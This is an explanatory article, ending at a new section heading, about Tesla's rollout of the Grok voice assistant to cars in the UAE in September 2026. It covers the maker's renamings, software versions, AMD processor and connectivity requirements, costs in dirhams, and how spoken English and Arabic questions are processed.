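# Tesla's Grok assistant in cars in the United Arab Emirates

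## What Grok is and how it came to Tesla cars

In September 2026 Tesla began offering Grok, a conversational AI assistant, in eligible cars in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) through a free software update. Owners there had found it on their screens by 27 September, according to *Tesla startet Grok in Israel, VAE, Saudi-Arabien und mehr* (Schock, 2026). The same update brought Grok to Israel, Saudi Arabia, Qatar and Jordan.

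Grok is both a family of AI models and the chatbot built on them. People use the chatbot on the web, in phone apps and on the social network X. In a Tesla, they talk to it and it answers aloud. As the French site Tesla Mag points out, Grok does not control the car's speed, steering or braking. A separate driver-assistance system, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), does that, but it requires an attentive driver.

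### Language models and older voice control

A large language model is an AI system trained on very large amounts of text to produce and interpret language. Its core is a network of adjustable numbers called parameters. Grok-1, an early version of Grok whose base model its maker published in March 2024, has 314 billion of them. During training, software feeds the network stretches of text, has it predict the next token (a word or a piece of one), and adjusts the parameters slightly to make the right token more probable. After a huge number of these adjustments, the network can continue almost any text plausibly. Further training, typically on sample conversations and ratings of answers, trains the model to answer questions. It generates each reply one token at a time, choosing each token based on the request and the reply so far.

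A language model normally generates its answers rather than looking them up, so it can handle a sentence that no programmer foresaw, but it can also produce a false statement as fluently as a true one. Its training data also ends at a certain date. Tesla Mag gives this date as May 2026 for Grok 4.7, which came out on 21 September 2026. Grok searches the web and X for later events. This newest model may not be the one that answers in a car, since Tesla Mag lists it as available in two coding products and through the developer interface but does not list cars.

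Older voice control works from a fixed list of commands. Speech recognition turns the driver's speech into words, and another program compares them with patterns that programmers wrote in advance, such as "navigate to" followed by a place or "set the temperature to" followed by a number. If a pattern matches, the car carries out the function attached to it. If a driver says the cabin is stuffy, the car does nothing unless programmers included that remark. Better systems accept many wordings for one command, but they are still limited to the commands programmers included. George (2025), in *Tesla's Grok AI Has Landed. Here's What We Know*, lists the usual commands as setting a destination, finding a charging station and adjusting the climate controls, and finds this range quite limited. Teslarati's *Tesla begins Grok AI chatbot rollout to Australia and New Zealand fleet* also contrasts assistants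 that rely on fixed prompts with one that converses.

A closed list of commands is more predictable than a language model. A recognised command produces the same result every time, and an unrecognised one usually does nothing, whereas a language model may answer the same request differently on two occasions. A language model also can't change a setting in the car by producing words alone. It needs to make a tool call, which is a structured instruction for other software to carry out.

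George noted that in the first American release, Grok sent no commands to the vehicle or its navigation and left Tesla's existing voice control unchanged. Drivers in July 2025 therefore used Grok for conversation and the existing system for voice commands. Tesla has since given Grok some control functions, and Tesla's *Q2 2026 Update* (2026) lists phone calls, music and climate controls among the summer's additions.

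### One maker, three names

Grok is a chatbot from xAI, an AI company that Elon Musk founded. xAI presented a prototype to a small group of American testers on 3 November 2023. It advertised Grok as modelled on *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*, with some wit, a rebellious streak and live access to posts on X. xAI later merged with X (Axios, *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out*, 2026). On 2 February 2026 SpaceX, Musk's rocket and satellite company, bought the combined business and made it a wholly owned subsidiary.

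The names changed later than the ownership. In May Musk announced that xAI would stop being a separate company and that its products would be branded SpaceXAI, according to Mesazhi's *xAI riemërtohet në SpaceXAI me një logo të re*. The company's account on X took that name only after SpaceX sold shares to the public in June. 24tv.ua's *Ілон Маск знову змінить назву SpaceXAI*, which draws on Reuters, puts the change in July.

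The name SpaceXAI lasted about three months. In September, President Donald Trump told the United Nations General Assembly that the word "artificial" made the technology sound fake and that he wanted to use "super intelligence" instead. Musk followed him on 4 October, when he said SpaceXAI would become SpaceXSI (Chu, *Elon Musk rebrands SpaceXAI following Trump directive*, 2026). The decision looks improvised, because Musk was replying to a user on X who had asked whether such a renaming was possible (Jalopnik, *Why SpaceXAI Is Rebranding As SpaceXSI*, 2026). The company's account and web address still had the old names at that point. By 12 October, the company was announcing products as SpaceX Super Intelligence (Teslarati, *SpaceX just combined Grok, Cursor, and X into one mega plan*, 2026).

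The UAE release therefore began about a week before Musk changed the name of Grok's maker from SpaceXAI to its current name, SpaceXSI. Press reports on Grok in Teslas use the maker's names inconsistently. The Independent's *Tesla rolls out Grok AI assistant to UK and Europe* credits xAI, which by then belonged to SpaceX, and Schock was still writing of an "xAI" account at the end of September. All three names refer to the same maker.

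### How Tesla is tied to it

Tesla does not own Grok. Its oldest tie to Grok's maker, SpaceX, is Musk, who is chief executive of both companies. In its report for the first quarter of 2026, Tesla (2026) accepts that accounting rules presume it has significant influence over SpaceX because they share a chief executive, but states that it does not control the company. Musk controls SpaceX, with 85.1% of the voting power according to Axios, and owns nearly a fifth of Tesla.

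On 16 January 2026, Tesla agreed to invest about $2 billion in xAI, together with a framework agreement to explore joint work on AI. Fortune (2026) reported that Musk told investors that many shareholders had asked for the investment and that it would eventually help Tesla manage its fleets of self-driving cars and humanoid robots. Tesla executives added that the company would save on its own AI work.

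Tesla never received the xAI shares. The purchase was still awaiting regulatory approval when SpaceX took over xAI about two weeks later, and the takeover converted Tesla's right to buy xAI preferred stock into a right to buy ordinary SpaceX stock. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Tesla’s $2 Billion xAI Bet Just Got Folded Into SpaceX* (2026) quotes the passage from SpaceX's stock-market filing. SpaceX issued 3.8 million shares to Tesla on 12 March, which became 18,990,195 after a stock split, less than 1% of SpaceX. Tesla valued the holding at $2,002 million on 31 March and booked a paper gain of $1 billion on it in the second quarter, as Asianet Newsable's *SPCX Gains After Hours Ahead Of Upcoming Starship Test Flight* (2026) reported. Adding the two gives a stake of about $3 billion at the end of June.

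xAI also buys from Tesla. In 2025 it bought $506 million of goods and services, mostly large batteries for its data centres, according to the same SpaceX filing (Electrek, 2026).

The investment does not explain why Teslas have Grok, because American cars had it six months before Tesla signed the agreement. If the corporate ties explain the choice of assistant at all, the shared chief executive is the likelier reason. Tesla and SpaceX may yet merge, which would put the car and its assistant under a single owner. *Tesla, SpaceX yet to agree on mega merger* (2026) reports that Tesla's chair, Robyn Denholm, told shareholders on 3 December 2026 that merger talks were making progress but had produced no agreement.

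### The releases before the Middle East

Tesla took Grok abroad in stages, and UAE owners waited about fourteen months longer than American ones.

- **July 2025:** the United States. New cars delivered from 12 July had Grok, George reported, only days after the chatbot had produced antisemitic posts on X.
- **October 2025:** Canada, as described in Tesla North's *Tesla Rolls Out Grok AI in Canada with 2025.38 Software Update*.
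- **16 February 2026:** France, the United Kingdom, Ireland, Germany, Switzerland, Austria, Italy, Portugal and Spain, in Tesla Mag's list.
- **24 February 2026:** Australia and New Zealand, a date given by O’Carroll (2026), in *Tesla launches 'Grok' AI assistant for New Zealand drivers*.
- **Early June 2026:** Malaysia, the Philippines, Hong Kong and, outside Asia, Chile. The source is News18a's *Tesla's In-Car AI Assistant Grok Expands to Chile, Malaysia* (2026).
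- **By the end of July 2026:** Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Thailand, Singapore, Turkey and India. Karal (2026), in *Yapay zeka asistanı Grok, Türkiye'deki Tesla modellerine geldi*, reported the Turkish start on 23 July, and Autocar India's *Tesla Model Y now available with Grok AI* the Indian one on 31 July.

The dates up to February are firm, apart from the exact day in Canada. The dates for Asia are less certain because several come from the blog of a company that sells car accessories. Basenor's *Grok Comes to Tesla Vehicles in India, Thailand & More* (2026) lists Malaysia and the Philippines as new markets in July, but News18a had already reported them in early June. Both could be right, because Tesla sends an update to a few cars first and to the rest over the following weeks. The date for Japan is the least certain, because Basenor's *Grok Launches in Japan* (2026) reports an official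 launch around 10 July without making clear whether that meant Grok in cars or the chatbot in general.

Belgium also joined late. Tesla Mag had found no Belgian announcement by 1 October, but The Brussels Times' *AI assistant Grok to be available for Belgian Tesla drivers* reports that Tesla had begun the release there. The functions it lists, including hands-free calls and climate control, match the summer update that Tesla announced on 21 July, so the Belgian release probably began that month or soon after.

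### Why other countries waited

Tesla has said very little about why other countries had to wait. The Independent's report on the European launch doesn't explain why it came seven months after the American one, and Teslarati's report on Australia and New Zealand gives no reason for the wait there. The only explanation is for Canada, and it is a poor one. Grok reportedly told Canadian users, in cars that already had it, that regulatory hurdles were still delaying its release. Tesla North took this to refer to the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, a proposal within Canada's Bill C-27, and wrote that xAI had chosen to comply in anticipation. But a chatbot's reply about its maker's plans is weak evidence, especially when it is wrong about the present. Bill C-27 had also died in January 2025, when Canada's Parliament was prorogued, half a year before Grok reached any Tesla.

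Privacy and AI rules do not explain the order in which European countries got Grok, though they may still have played some part. The Czech Republic and Germany apply the same European Union law on both subjects, yet in June, four months after the German release, News18a still listed the Czech Republic and Norway among the places without Grok.

Language seems to explain the order of the European releases better, though this is an inference from the list and nobody at Tesla has confirmed it. English, French, German, Italian, Portuguese and Spanish serve nearly everyone in the first nine countries, while Czech and Norwegian drivers, and Dutch speakers in Belgium, would have needed another language. South Korea is a counterexample, because according to Basenor its release was in English only, with Korean to come later. Basenor expected the same for India, but when Autocar India reported the launch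 there, Grok could already converse in Hindi and five other Indian languages.

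## The UAE release: dates, software versions and eligible cars

Owners in the UAE got Grok in the second half of September 2026, but reports differ on the exact day. On 16 September, Tesla's account for Europe, the Middle East and Africa announced that the assistant would soon come to the Middle East and Morocco, but gave no date (Nadia El A., *« Hey Grok »*, 2026). A day later, The Arabian Post reported that the UAE release had already begun with software version 2026.32.6. On 20 September, Not a Tesla App, an American site that follows Tesla's software, wrote that Tesla had not yet released this version to the public. A week later, the site reported that the next version, 2026.32.7, had enabled Grok in the UAE and four other countries.

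The reports of 17 and 20 September can't both be right about a public release. The Arabian Post may have mistaken an announcement for a launch, since its report came one day after Tesla's post. Or a few cars in the UAE may already have had the software. Tesla tests updates on its employees' cars first, as Tesla Oracle's *Grok comes to Tesla vehicles in the 2025.26 software update* (2025) described for the first version with Grok.

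Version 2026.32.6 may never have reached many customers. Tesla has skipped a version for most cars before. In August 2025, most went straight from 2025.26.4 to 2025.26.7 without receiving 2025.26.6, according to Tesla Oracle's *Tesla begins wide release of the 2025.26.7 update* (2025).

Schock also gives a UAE start around 17 September, but he takes the date from local media, so it adds little to The Arabian Post's report. His article needs some caution because he discloses that he produces such texts with AI tools, and he wrongly writes that Tesla has not announced Grok for Germany, where drivers had been using it since February. The useful parts are the Not a Tesla App report it summarises and the confirmations from owners in the UAE and Israel.

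This evidence best fits a public launch between 20 and 27 September. Owners already had Grok on their screens before the end of September, so the October launch date in some summaries can at most be when the update reached the remaining cars.

### How an over-the-air update reaches a car

An over-the-air update is new software that a car downloads through a mobile or Wi-Fi connection. Tesla gives each update a version number, such as 2026.32.7. The 2026 is the year, and the 32 is the main branch, a new edition of the car's software. Branch numbers roughly follow the weeks of the year, and week 32 of 2026 began on 3 August. The 7 is a point release, a smaller revision of the same branch. Each part is read as a separate whole number, so version 2026.2.6, which brought Grok to Europe in February, is older than version 2026.20, which came out around the start of June.

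Version 2026.32.7 was a point release that opened an existing feature to new countries in the Middle East. Point releases are often more minor. Tesla Oracle, for example, describes 2025.26.7 as a minor update with bug fixes and security improvements.

After the internal tests, Tesla sends the update out in waves, so that a fault can show up in some cars before it reaches all of them. A well-documented example from outside the UAE is version 2025.26.7, which Tesla began sending out on 10 August 2025. Few cars received it on the first day, but several large waves followed, and by 14 August more than 15% of the cars tracked by TeslaFi had it. TeslaFi logs data only from cars whose owners sign up, so the share across all Teslas may have been different.

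In Australia, Tesla released Grok in waves based on hardware. Cars with the older driver-assistance computer, Hardware 3, got the update first, and cars with Hardware 4 were to follow over the next few days, according to techAU's *Grok goes down under. LLM-powered voice assistant now in Australian Teslas*. Owners there could expect a notice in the Tesla app when their car's turn came. The order in the UAE is not known, but two similar cars in Dubai could easily have received Grok several days apart.

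The car then downloads the file. The *Subscription Agreement* (2026), Tesla's UAE contract for Full Self-Driving, says that updates typically arrive over Wi-Fi or another data connection and that the owner pays any extra data costs. Full Self-Driving is a different product from Grok, but both depend on the same kind of update.

Downloading the new software changes nothing the driver can see. The car must be parked to install it and cannot be driven until the installation ends. Owners normally start the installation themselves or schedule it. Since spring 2026 they have also had an auto-install option, which S&P Global AutoTechInsight's *Tesla launches Spring Update 2026 software with ‘Hey Grok’ and more* lists among the additions.

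Even then, Grok appears only if Tesla has enabled it for the region. Version 2026.20, for example, added it in Malaysia but not in Norway, according to IT之家's *特斯拉Grok车载AI助手全球版图再扩张，登陆智利、马来西亚等市场* (2026). An owner in the UAE could likewise have kept their software up to date all summer without getting Grok.

It is less clear how a car determines its region for Grok. For Full Self-Driving, Tesla states in the UAE contract that the system switches off automatically outside approved countries, and it forbids owners to bypass country restrictions. Grok may work the same way, or it may depend on the market for which Tesla built or sold the car. The difference would matter to a UAE owner who drives to Oman, which was not included in the September release.

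### The processor

Grok requires an AMD infotainment processor, which runs the car's central screen. Tesla's *Grok*, a support page for American owners, lists AMD-equipped versions of the Model S, Model 3, Model X, Model Y and Cybertruck. Older cars have an Intel Atom processor, and Particle.news' *Tesla Brings xAI’s Grok In-Car Assistant to Nine European Markets* states that they are excluded. Reports on the Middle East and Morocco give the same requirement.

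Sources differ slightly on when Tesla made the change:

- heise online's *Tesla releases AI chatbot Grok for vehicles in Europe* dates the AMD processor in new cars to mid-2021.
- The Tech Outlook's *Grok rolling out in Tesla vehicles in Europe* gives 2021 for the Model S, Model X and Model Y, mid-2021 for the Model 3, and every Cybertruck.
- techAU has the processor arriving with the 2022 model year of the Model 3 and Model Y.

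Tesla may have switched processors at different times in different factories, which would make all three roughly right for their own markets. A UAE buyer can usually tell which processor a car has from its year. For example, a Model 3 from 2019 has the Intel processor and a Model Y from 2023 has the AMD one. The year is not enough for a Model 3 or Model Y from 2021, but the owner can find the processor on the touchscreen under "Controls", then "Software", then "Additional Vehicle Information".

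As techAU points out, the screen's AMD processor is separate from the driver-assistance computer, which Tesla sells in generations called Hardware 3 and Hardware 4. A car with Hardware 3 can run Grok if its screen has the AMD processor, and buying Full Self-Driving does not enable Grok in a car without that processor.

The language model runs on the servers of Grok's maker, so the Intel processor's inability to run it can't be the reason for the exclusion. Tesla may have excluded these cars because the older processor handles the app and audio too slowly, or because it does not want to maintain a second version for ageing cars, but both explanations are guesses. On its American page, Tesla leaves open whether later updates will bring Grok to more vehicles, but it makes no promise about Intel cars.

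### Software version and connection

The minimum software version depends on the country. In the United States, Tesla requires 2025.26, the branch that introduced Grok, or later. For Morocco, which Tesla announced together with the Middle East, Journal du Canada gives the minimum as 2026.32.6. The version reported in the UAE, 2026.32.7, meets that minimum. American instructions can therefore mislead owners in Dubai, where a car with version 2026.20 meets the American requirement but does not have Grok. The installed version is listed under "Controls" and "Software", and Grok should appear among the apps automatically once a compatible car has the required version.

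Grok also needs a data connection, because each request goes to a server. Tesla accepts either Premium Connectivity, its paid mobile data subscription, or Wi-Fi, which Tesla says must be stable. A phone hotspot counts as Wi-Fi, according to heise online.

A Tesla without the subscription can still go online. Nuno explains in *Tesla Premium Connectivity* that every Tesla has both a Wi-Fi and a mobile modem. Each car also comes with Standard Connectivity, a basic package that Tesla includes at no extra cost for eight years from delivery or first use. Tesla's *Connectivity* page for Saudi Arabia describes it as basic maps and navigation, music over Bluetooth and most connected features over Wi-Fi. A car on this package can thus fetch map data over the mobile network, but Tesla doesn't let it use that network for Grok, although the modem could carry both.

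### What Grok costs in the UAE

The update is free, but Premium Connectivity is not. In July 2026 Tesla told owners in the UAE that it would charge 59 dirhams a month for it from September, according to Emarat Al Youm's *يبلغ 59 درهماً.. تسلا تفرض اشتراكاً شهرياً على ملاك مركباتها في الإمارات* (2026). That is about $16 at the dirham's fixed exchange rate. American owners pay $9.99 a month or $99 a year, before tax, according to Tesla's *Connectivity* page for the United States. Full Self-Driving costs 419 dirhams a month in the UAE, according to Emarat Al Youm.

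The newspaper's list of what the fee covers includes live traffic display, satellite maps, video and music streaming, the web browser, karaoke and remote viewing of the car's security cameras. The list does not include Grok, which Tesla did not announce for the region until seven weeks later.

UAE owners were unhappy about the fee. One commentator asked whether people who had spent hundreds of thousands of dirhams on a car should pay monthly for some of its features. Another, Khalid Al Shibli, joked that next time the car would refuse to move until its owner had verified an account on X. Both were objecting to paying for features that had previously come with the car. Tesla made a similar change in Colombia, where owners were to lose their free premium service at the end of September, according to Semana's *¿Su Tesla deja de funcionar si no paga la membresía premium?*. Grok arrived in the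 UAE in the same month that owners were due to start paying for its mobile connection.

The price is better documented than the start of billing. On 28 September, Tesla's Saudi page still described the monthly subscription in the future tense and did not list Saudi Arabia or the UAE among the countries where customers could subscribe. Tesla may have postponed the charge in the Gulf, or it may have been slow to correct the page. Owners can check in the Tesla app, under "Upgrades" and "Software Upgrades", where there is an option to subscribe for eligible cars.

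Some owners will have Premium Connectivity without paying for it yet. According to the Saudi page, orders of the Model 3, Model Y and Cybertruck come with a trial. In mid-September, Tesla's *Connectivity* page for Qatar also listed free Premium Connectivity with new Model S and Model X cars from stock. The UAE terms may differ from those in these neighbouring markets.

Owners do not need the subscription to receive the update. Semana lists software updates among what Colombian owners keep on the free package, and nothing suggests a different rule in the UAE. Owners also do not need a Grok account or subscription for basic use. An exception is Grok Bot, a version of Grok that carries out multi-step tasks in outside services, such as ordering groceries. Teslarati's *Tesla integrates Grok Bot into its vehicles for the ultimate personal assistant* (2026) reports that Tesla launched it on 22 September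 for subscribers to SuperGrok Heavy, a paid Grok plan. Schock lists it among the functions still to come for owners in the Middle East.

### What Tesla can change

In September, UAE owners got Grok free and without needing an account, but Tesla can withdraw this offer. On its American page, Tesla reserves the right to change or end Grok's availability at any time. It also says that owners need no account "at this time" and that this may change.

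The UAE contract for Full Self-Driving is much more generous to the customer. Tesla agrees to announce price changes at least 30 days ahead, change features only for a valid reason, and let subscribers cancel free of charge if a change harms their use more than slightly. An owner who pays 59 dirhams a month mainly to talk to Grok may not have the same protection, because the fee is for a data connection and Grok is an extra that needs one. If Tesla withdrew Grok, the owner would probably have to cancel the data subscription separately. Under the British terms for Premium Connectivity, at least, Tesla charges the fee every month until the customer cancels.

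### Three cars in Dubai

One example is a 2025 Model Y, which has the AMD processor, with a Premium Connectivity subscription. When the rollout reaches the car's wave, the owner installs version 2026.32.7 and finds Grok in the App Launcher, the menu of apps on the central screen. Grok then works wherever the car has mobile reception, without an account. The only regular cost is the 59 dirhams the owner already pays for maps and streaming.

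If the same owner cancels the subscription, or the trial that came with the car runs out, the car still gets the update and keeps Grok on its screen. Grok works over the home Wi-Fi but loses its connection soon after the car leaves the garage. To keep using it, the driver has to share a phone's connection with the car and pay for the data through the phone plan. Someone with a generous plan may find this good enough, but they have to switch on the hotspot before setting off, and Grok stops working if the phone loses its connection.

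A 2019 Model 3 with an Intel processor cannot get Grok, even if its owner pays for Premium Connectivity, which provides streaming and satellite maps. The car may well receive the same numbered update as the Model Y, but with other changes. It keeps Tesla's older voice commands, and the owner can still use the Grok app on a phone, though the app is not linked to the car's navigation or climate controls. Tesla does not commit to paying for a replacement processor. In its UAE contract for Full Self-Driving, it rules out liability for the parts and labour needed to make an older car ready for new software. Under the same contract, cars past their warranty may miss new features, or stop getting updates altogether, because of their age or their parts.

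## How a spoken question becomes an answer, in English and in Arabic

A driver on the motorway from Dubai to Abu Dhabi asks whether the Louvre Abu Dhabi is open now. Museums change their hours, so Grok needs to search the web instead of relying on its training data. The car has to capture the question, send it to a distant server and play back the answer within about the time a passenger would take to reply.

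### From the wake phrase to the server

The driver starts Grok by saying "Hey Grok" or by holding down the voice button on the steering wheel. The wake phrase came with Tesla's spring update of April 2026 and works only after the owner turns it on. Tesla Mag found the setting in French cars under "Controls", "Audio" and "Grok Settings". In most voice assistants, a small program on the device checks sound for the wake phrase and sends nothing to a server until it detects a match. Judging from these assistants, Grok in a Tesla probably works the same way. The button is more reliable in a loud cabin, where the program may miss the phrase.

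The microphones turn sound into a series of numbers. xAI's *Speech to Speech*, a guide for companies that build products on Grok's voice system, lists a default of 24,000 measurements a second. Raw audio at that rate takes up 48 kilobytes a second, which compression can reduce to about 4, according to xAI's *Speech to Text*, the guide to a separate transcription product. A three-second question is then about 12 kilobytes, much less than a typical photo, so even a slow mobile connection can carry it. Tesla may use different settings.

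The microphones also pick up tyres, wind, air conditioning and passengers, and other people's voices seem to cause the most transcription errors. In *Beyond Word Error Rate*, Mansoor, Bhatti and colleagues (2026) tested eleven transcription systems, none of them Grok. On recordings from a distant microphone with several people talking in the background, error rates ran from 38.7% to 94.9%, mostly because the systems left words out. On a different set of English messages that one person read near a running fan, the rates were 2.5% to 11.4%. The texts and microphones also differed, so this isn't a strict comparison.

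Software also has to detect when the driver starts and stops speaking, a step known as voice activity detection. In July 2026, the default threshold in xAI's *Speech to Speech API* was 0.85 on a scale from 0.1 to 0.9, where a higher value requires louder speech. The system also kept the third of a second of audio before the detected start to avoid cutting off the first word. The end of a question is harder to detect because drivers may pause partway through. If the driver says "Is the Louvre", hesitates, and then adds "Abu Dhabi open now", a system that responds too early may answer about the Louvre in Paris. For its transcription product, xAI offers an extra model that predicts at each pause whether the speaker has finished.

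Even a good speech model can't transcribe words that a detector has mistaken for silence and discarded. When Mansoor and colleagues put a detector that removed apparent silence in front of Whisper, an open speech recognition model, Whisper's error rate on whispered English rose from 10.1% to 51.4%. Few drivers whisper, but the same problem could affect a soft-spoken passenger in the back row.

The car sends the audio over Wi-Fi or the mobile network, which techAU reported is 4G in Australian cars. In the developer version, the connection stays open in both directions and the audio travels in small pieces, so most of the question has reached the server by the time the driver stops talking.

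### Finding the opening hours

On the server, the model has to work out which museum the driver means and recognise that "now" calls for current information. It then calls a web search tool. xAI's *Grok Voice Agent API* (2025) includes a sample setup for an in-car assistant with three tools: web search, a search of posts on X, and a navigation search. The web search runs on xAI's servers, not in the car. It returns text from web pages, and the model generates its reply from that text and the driver's question.

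To interpret "now", the system also needs the local time. A developer can attach a country, a city and a time zone to each search. Without that information, a system could compare Abu Dhabi's opening hours with the time in California. Even if it recognises every word and has the right time zone, its answer can still be wrong. During Ramadan, when many attractions change their hours, the search might return a page with the museum's usual ones. It might also return the hours of the museum's restaurant. Before driving an hour to get there, it is worth asking Grok where the hours come from.

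The reply often begins before the search has finished. xAI's *Introducing Grok Voice 2.0* says that the company's voice models reason while they speak, and that tool calls usually run before the end of the first sentence. The driver might therefore hear a short remark about checking the hours, followed by the hours.

### When the connection drops

If the signal fails while the driver is speaking, the server receives only part of the question. If it fails later, the answer may never arrive or may break off. This is more likely in an underground car park in Dubai than on the motorway.

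When the connection drops, the developer version can keep the earlier turns of the conversation on the server and restore them once the device reconnects, so a follow-up such as "and tomorrow?" still makes sense. xAI leaves this feature off by default, and it is not publicly known whether Tesla has turned it on. Tesla's older voice commands are no substitute because they can't look up a museum's hours.

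### Two designs for a voice assistant

The older design is a chain of three programs. Speech recognition turns the audio into text, a language model writes a reply, and speech synthesis turns the reply into sound. Engineers can read the text that passes between the programs and can replace any one program. But each program adds delay, and the transcript loses the driver's tone of voice. Speech recognition errors also carry over into the later steps. If the first program writes "the loofah Abu Dhabi" instead of "the Louvre Abu Dhabi", the language model has no recording to check the text against.

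The newer design is a single speech-to-speech model. It divides sound into short segments, represents them as tokens, and continues the sequence much as a text model continues a sentence, except that its output can include sound. It can use the hesitation and emphasis in a speaker's voice, and it does not have to wait for a finished transcript, but it is harder to find out afterwards why it misunderstood a question.

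xAI, Grok's maker, calls the newer Grok Voice 2.0 a speech-to-speech model. LiveKit, an xAI partner, writes in *Introducing the Grok Voice Agent API in partnership with xAI* that a single model handles speech input and output for Grok in the phone apps and in Teslas.

One detail in the developer guide fits this description less well. Developers can supply a respelling for a name that Grok mispronounces, and xAI says the system swaps it into the model's output before text-to-speech. The reply therefore seems to exist as text before a later step turns it into sound. Grok may take in audio directly but write its reply as text and then convert it to speech, or one model may produce the text and the sound together.

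### Delay and test results

In December 2025 xAI gave the average time to the first sound of a reply as less than one second, and LiveKit put it at under 700 milliseconds. For Grok Voice 2.0, which became the default for developers in August 2026, xAI published measurements by Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models:

| Model | Time to first sound | Big Bench Audio | Full Duplex Bench | τ-voice Bench |
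|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok Voice 2.0 | 0.70 s | 97.2% | 95.1% | 56.5% |
| Grok Voice 1.0 | 1.25 s | 97.1% | 77.8% | 52.1% |
| GPT-Realtime-2.1 (high) | not given | 96.0% | 95.7% | 45.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash (high) | 2.98 s | 96.6% | 74.3% | 37.7% |

Big Bench Audio consists of spoken reasoning questions, nearly all of which the leading models now answer correctly. Full Duplex Bench measures how well a model handles the flow of a conversation. The τ-voice Bench is closest to conditions in a car. The Tech Outlook's *xAI officially introduces Grok Voice Think Fast 1.0* explains that it includes noise, accents and interruptions. Grok Voice 2.0 scored highest of the four models on the τ-voice Bench but still failed more than two-fifths of the test.

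The 1.25 seconds for Grok Voice 1.0 is hard to reconcile with LiveKit's figure of under 0.7 seconds. The figures may be for different models, since xAI replaced its first voice model in spring 2026 with one that reasons in the background. Either way, Grok Voice 2.0 is fast for its kind. *OpenAI Challenges Speech-to-Speech Leaders* gives 1.12 to 2.33 seconds for OpenAI's GPT-Realtime-2, depending on how much the model reasons, and notes that live conversation benefits from delays below half a second.

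A driver in the UAE may wait longer than these figures suggest, because the mobile network and the distance to the server both add delay. The first sound the driver hears may also be only "let me check", before the assistant gives the opening hours.

It is also unclear which version of Grok Voice answers in a Tesla. xAI lists Grok Voice 3.0 as the current model in its developer guide, but its August 2026 statement about Tesla refers to "Grok Voice" without a version number. The results for Grok Voice 2.0 therefore show what xAI's technology can do, but may not describe the model in UAE cars.

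### Is Arabic among the 25 languages?

On 19 August 2026, about a month before the UAE release, xAI stated in *How Tesla enables drivers to control the car with Grok Voice* (2026) that Grok Voice gives drivers the same experience in dozens of markets and 25 languages. It did not name the languages. In December 2025, xAI had called Tesla "a critical design partner" for the developer version and written that this version was running Grok in millions of vehicles.

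Arabic is very probably one of the 25 languages. xAI's developer guide lists Arabic for Egypt, Saudi Arabia and the UAE, and has included the UAE entry since at least July. According to the guide, the model detects the language and replies in it without any setting. *Grok Voice Transcribe*, xAI's August page for its separate transcription product, also lists Arabic among 25 or more languages. Drivers should be able to use any of the voices in Arabic. British drivers can choose between Ara, Eve, Leo, Rex and Sal, according to The Independent's *Grok AI gets a ‘sexy’ personality for UK Tesla owners*, and SpaceXSI's *Voice Overview* states that all its built-in voices can speak every supported language.

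There is no firm confirmation that Grok understands and speaks Arabic in a UAE Tesla. Tesla can restrict the languages in its cars, because developers can instruct the model to always answer in a particular one. It does not limit Grok to English everywhere, since Grok could converse in Hindi at the Indian launch. According to *Grok AI Now Speaks 5 European Languages*, Basenor's guide for European owners, Grok replies in the car's display language, which doesn't match the automatic language detection that xAI describes. A UAE owner can check by pressing the voice button and asking a question in Arabic with the screen in English, then trying another display language if Grok answers in English.

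Many people in the UAE speak neither English nor Arabic at home. The developer guides cover some of their languages, but the speech-to-speech and transcription lists differ:

| Language | In the speech-to-speech list | In the transcription list |
|---|---|---|
| Arabic (UAE) | yes | yes |
| English | yes | yes |
| Hindi | yes | yes |
| Bengali | yes | no |
| Urdu | no | yes |
| Filipino | no | yes |
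| Persian | no | yes |
| Malayalam | no | no |

The speech-to-speech list is more relevant for a car. A language with a "no" there may still work, because xAI says the model can converse in further languages with varying accuracy.

### Word error rate

Researchers usually measure speech recognition by word error rate. They compare the system's transcript with a correct one and count the substitutions (wrong words), deletions (missing words) and insertions (extra words):

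Word error rate = (substitutions + deletions + insertions) / words spoken

Suppose the driver asks, "Is the museum on Saadiyat Island still open this evening?" and the system transcribes it as "Is the museum on Saturday Island open this evening please?" It has replaced "Saadiyat" with "Saturday", left out "still" and added "please". Three errors in a ten-word question give a word error rate of 3/10, or 30%.

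The three errors count equally, but their effects are very different. Dropping "still" and adding "please" don't change the question's meaning. Replacing "Saadiyat" with "Saturday" may make the search fail, yet a transcript with that single mistake would have an error rate of only 10%. The rate can also exceed 100%, because a system can add more words than the speaker said.

Word error rate is only indirect evidence of how well a speech-to-speech model answers questions. The model may answer correctly even if its written transcript would contain mistakes, and it may give a wrong answer after transcribing every word correctly.

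### Why Arabic is harder

Modern Standard Arabic is used in news broadcasts, schoolbooks and official documents, but people speak a dialect at home and in the car. The driver's question, "Is the museum open now?", would be *hal al-mathaf maftuh al-an?* in the standard language. An Emirati would more naturally ask *al-mathaf maftuh al-hin?*, with a different word for "now" and no opening question word. Pronunciation also differs. Coffee is *qahwa* in the standard language and often *gahwa* in the Gulf, and a mosque can be a *masyid* instead of a *masjid*. A system trained mainly on news broadcasts has had relatively few examples of these dialect forms to learn from.

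Arabic dialects have no standard spelling, which complicates both training and testing. Two people can write the same Emirati sentence differently, and a test that accepts only one version will count the other as wrong. Some of the error in the published figures therefore comes from spelling, and researchers also count errors letter by letter to see how much. In *Almieyar*, a September 2026 test of Arabic speech recognition, some weaker systems got many letters right in words that were counted as wrong.

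UAE drivers may also switch languages within a conversation, for example by asking in Arabic for the nearest "supercharger". Mansoor and colleagues built 100 recordings that joined a clip in English with one in another language. With only English selected, three of the systems lost the other language in 86% to 99% of the recordings. With both languages selected, they still lost it in 33% to 46%. Other systems did much better, and three of them lost it in at most 20% of the recordings even with only English selected. The language and the speaker both changed between sentences, so the test does not cover a single foreign word within a sentence.

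xAI states that Grok can change languages in mid-conversation. If Tesla fixes the language to match the car's display, however, that ability may not help a driver who mixes the two.

Place names cause trouble in both languages. The same district may appear on English maps and signs as Jumeirah, Jumeira or Jumairah. In Arabic, the name of the city of Al Ain can also mean "the eye" or "the spring", and only context tells them apart. Even in English, all eleven systems in the test by Mansoor and colleagues wrote names correctly less often than other words. The gap was largest for Deepgram, at 9.7 percentage points, and only that gap was statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons.

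Developers can reduce this problem by giving Grok a list of names to expect. xAI allows up to 100 terms at a time and lets developers change the list during a conversation. A hundred names would not cover all of Dubai, but a car could send the names of the nearest districts and landmarks and update them as it moves. Whether Tesla does this is unknown.

### How well machines recognise Gulf Arabic

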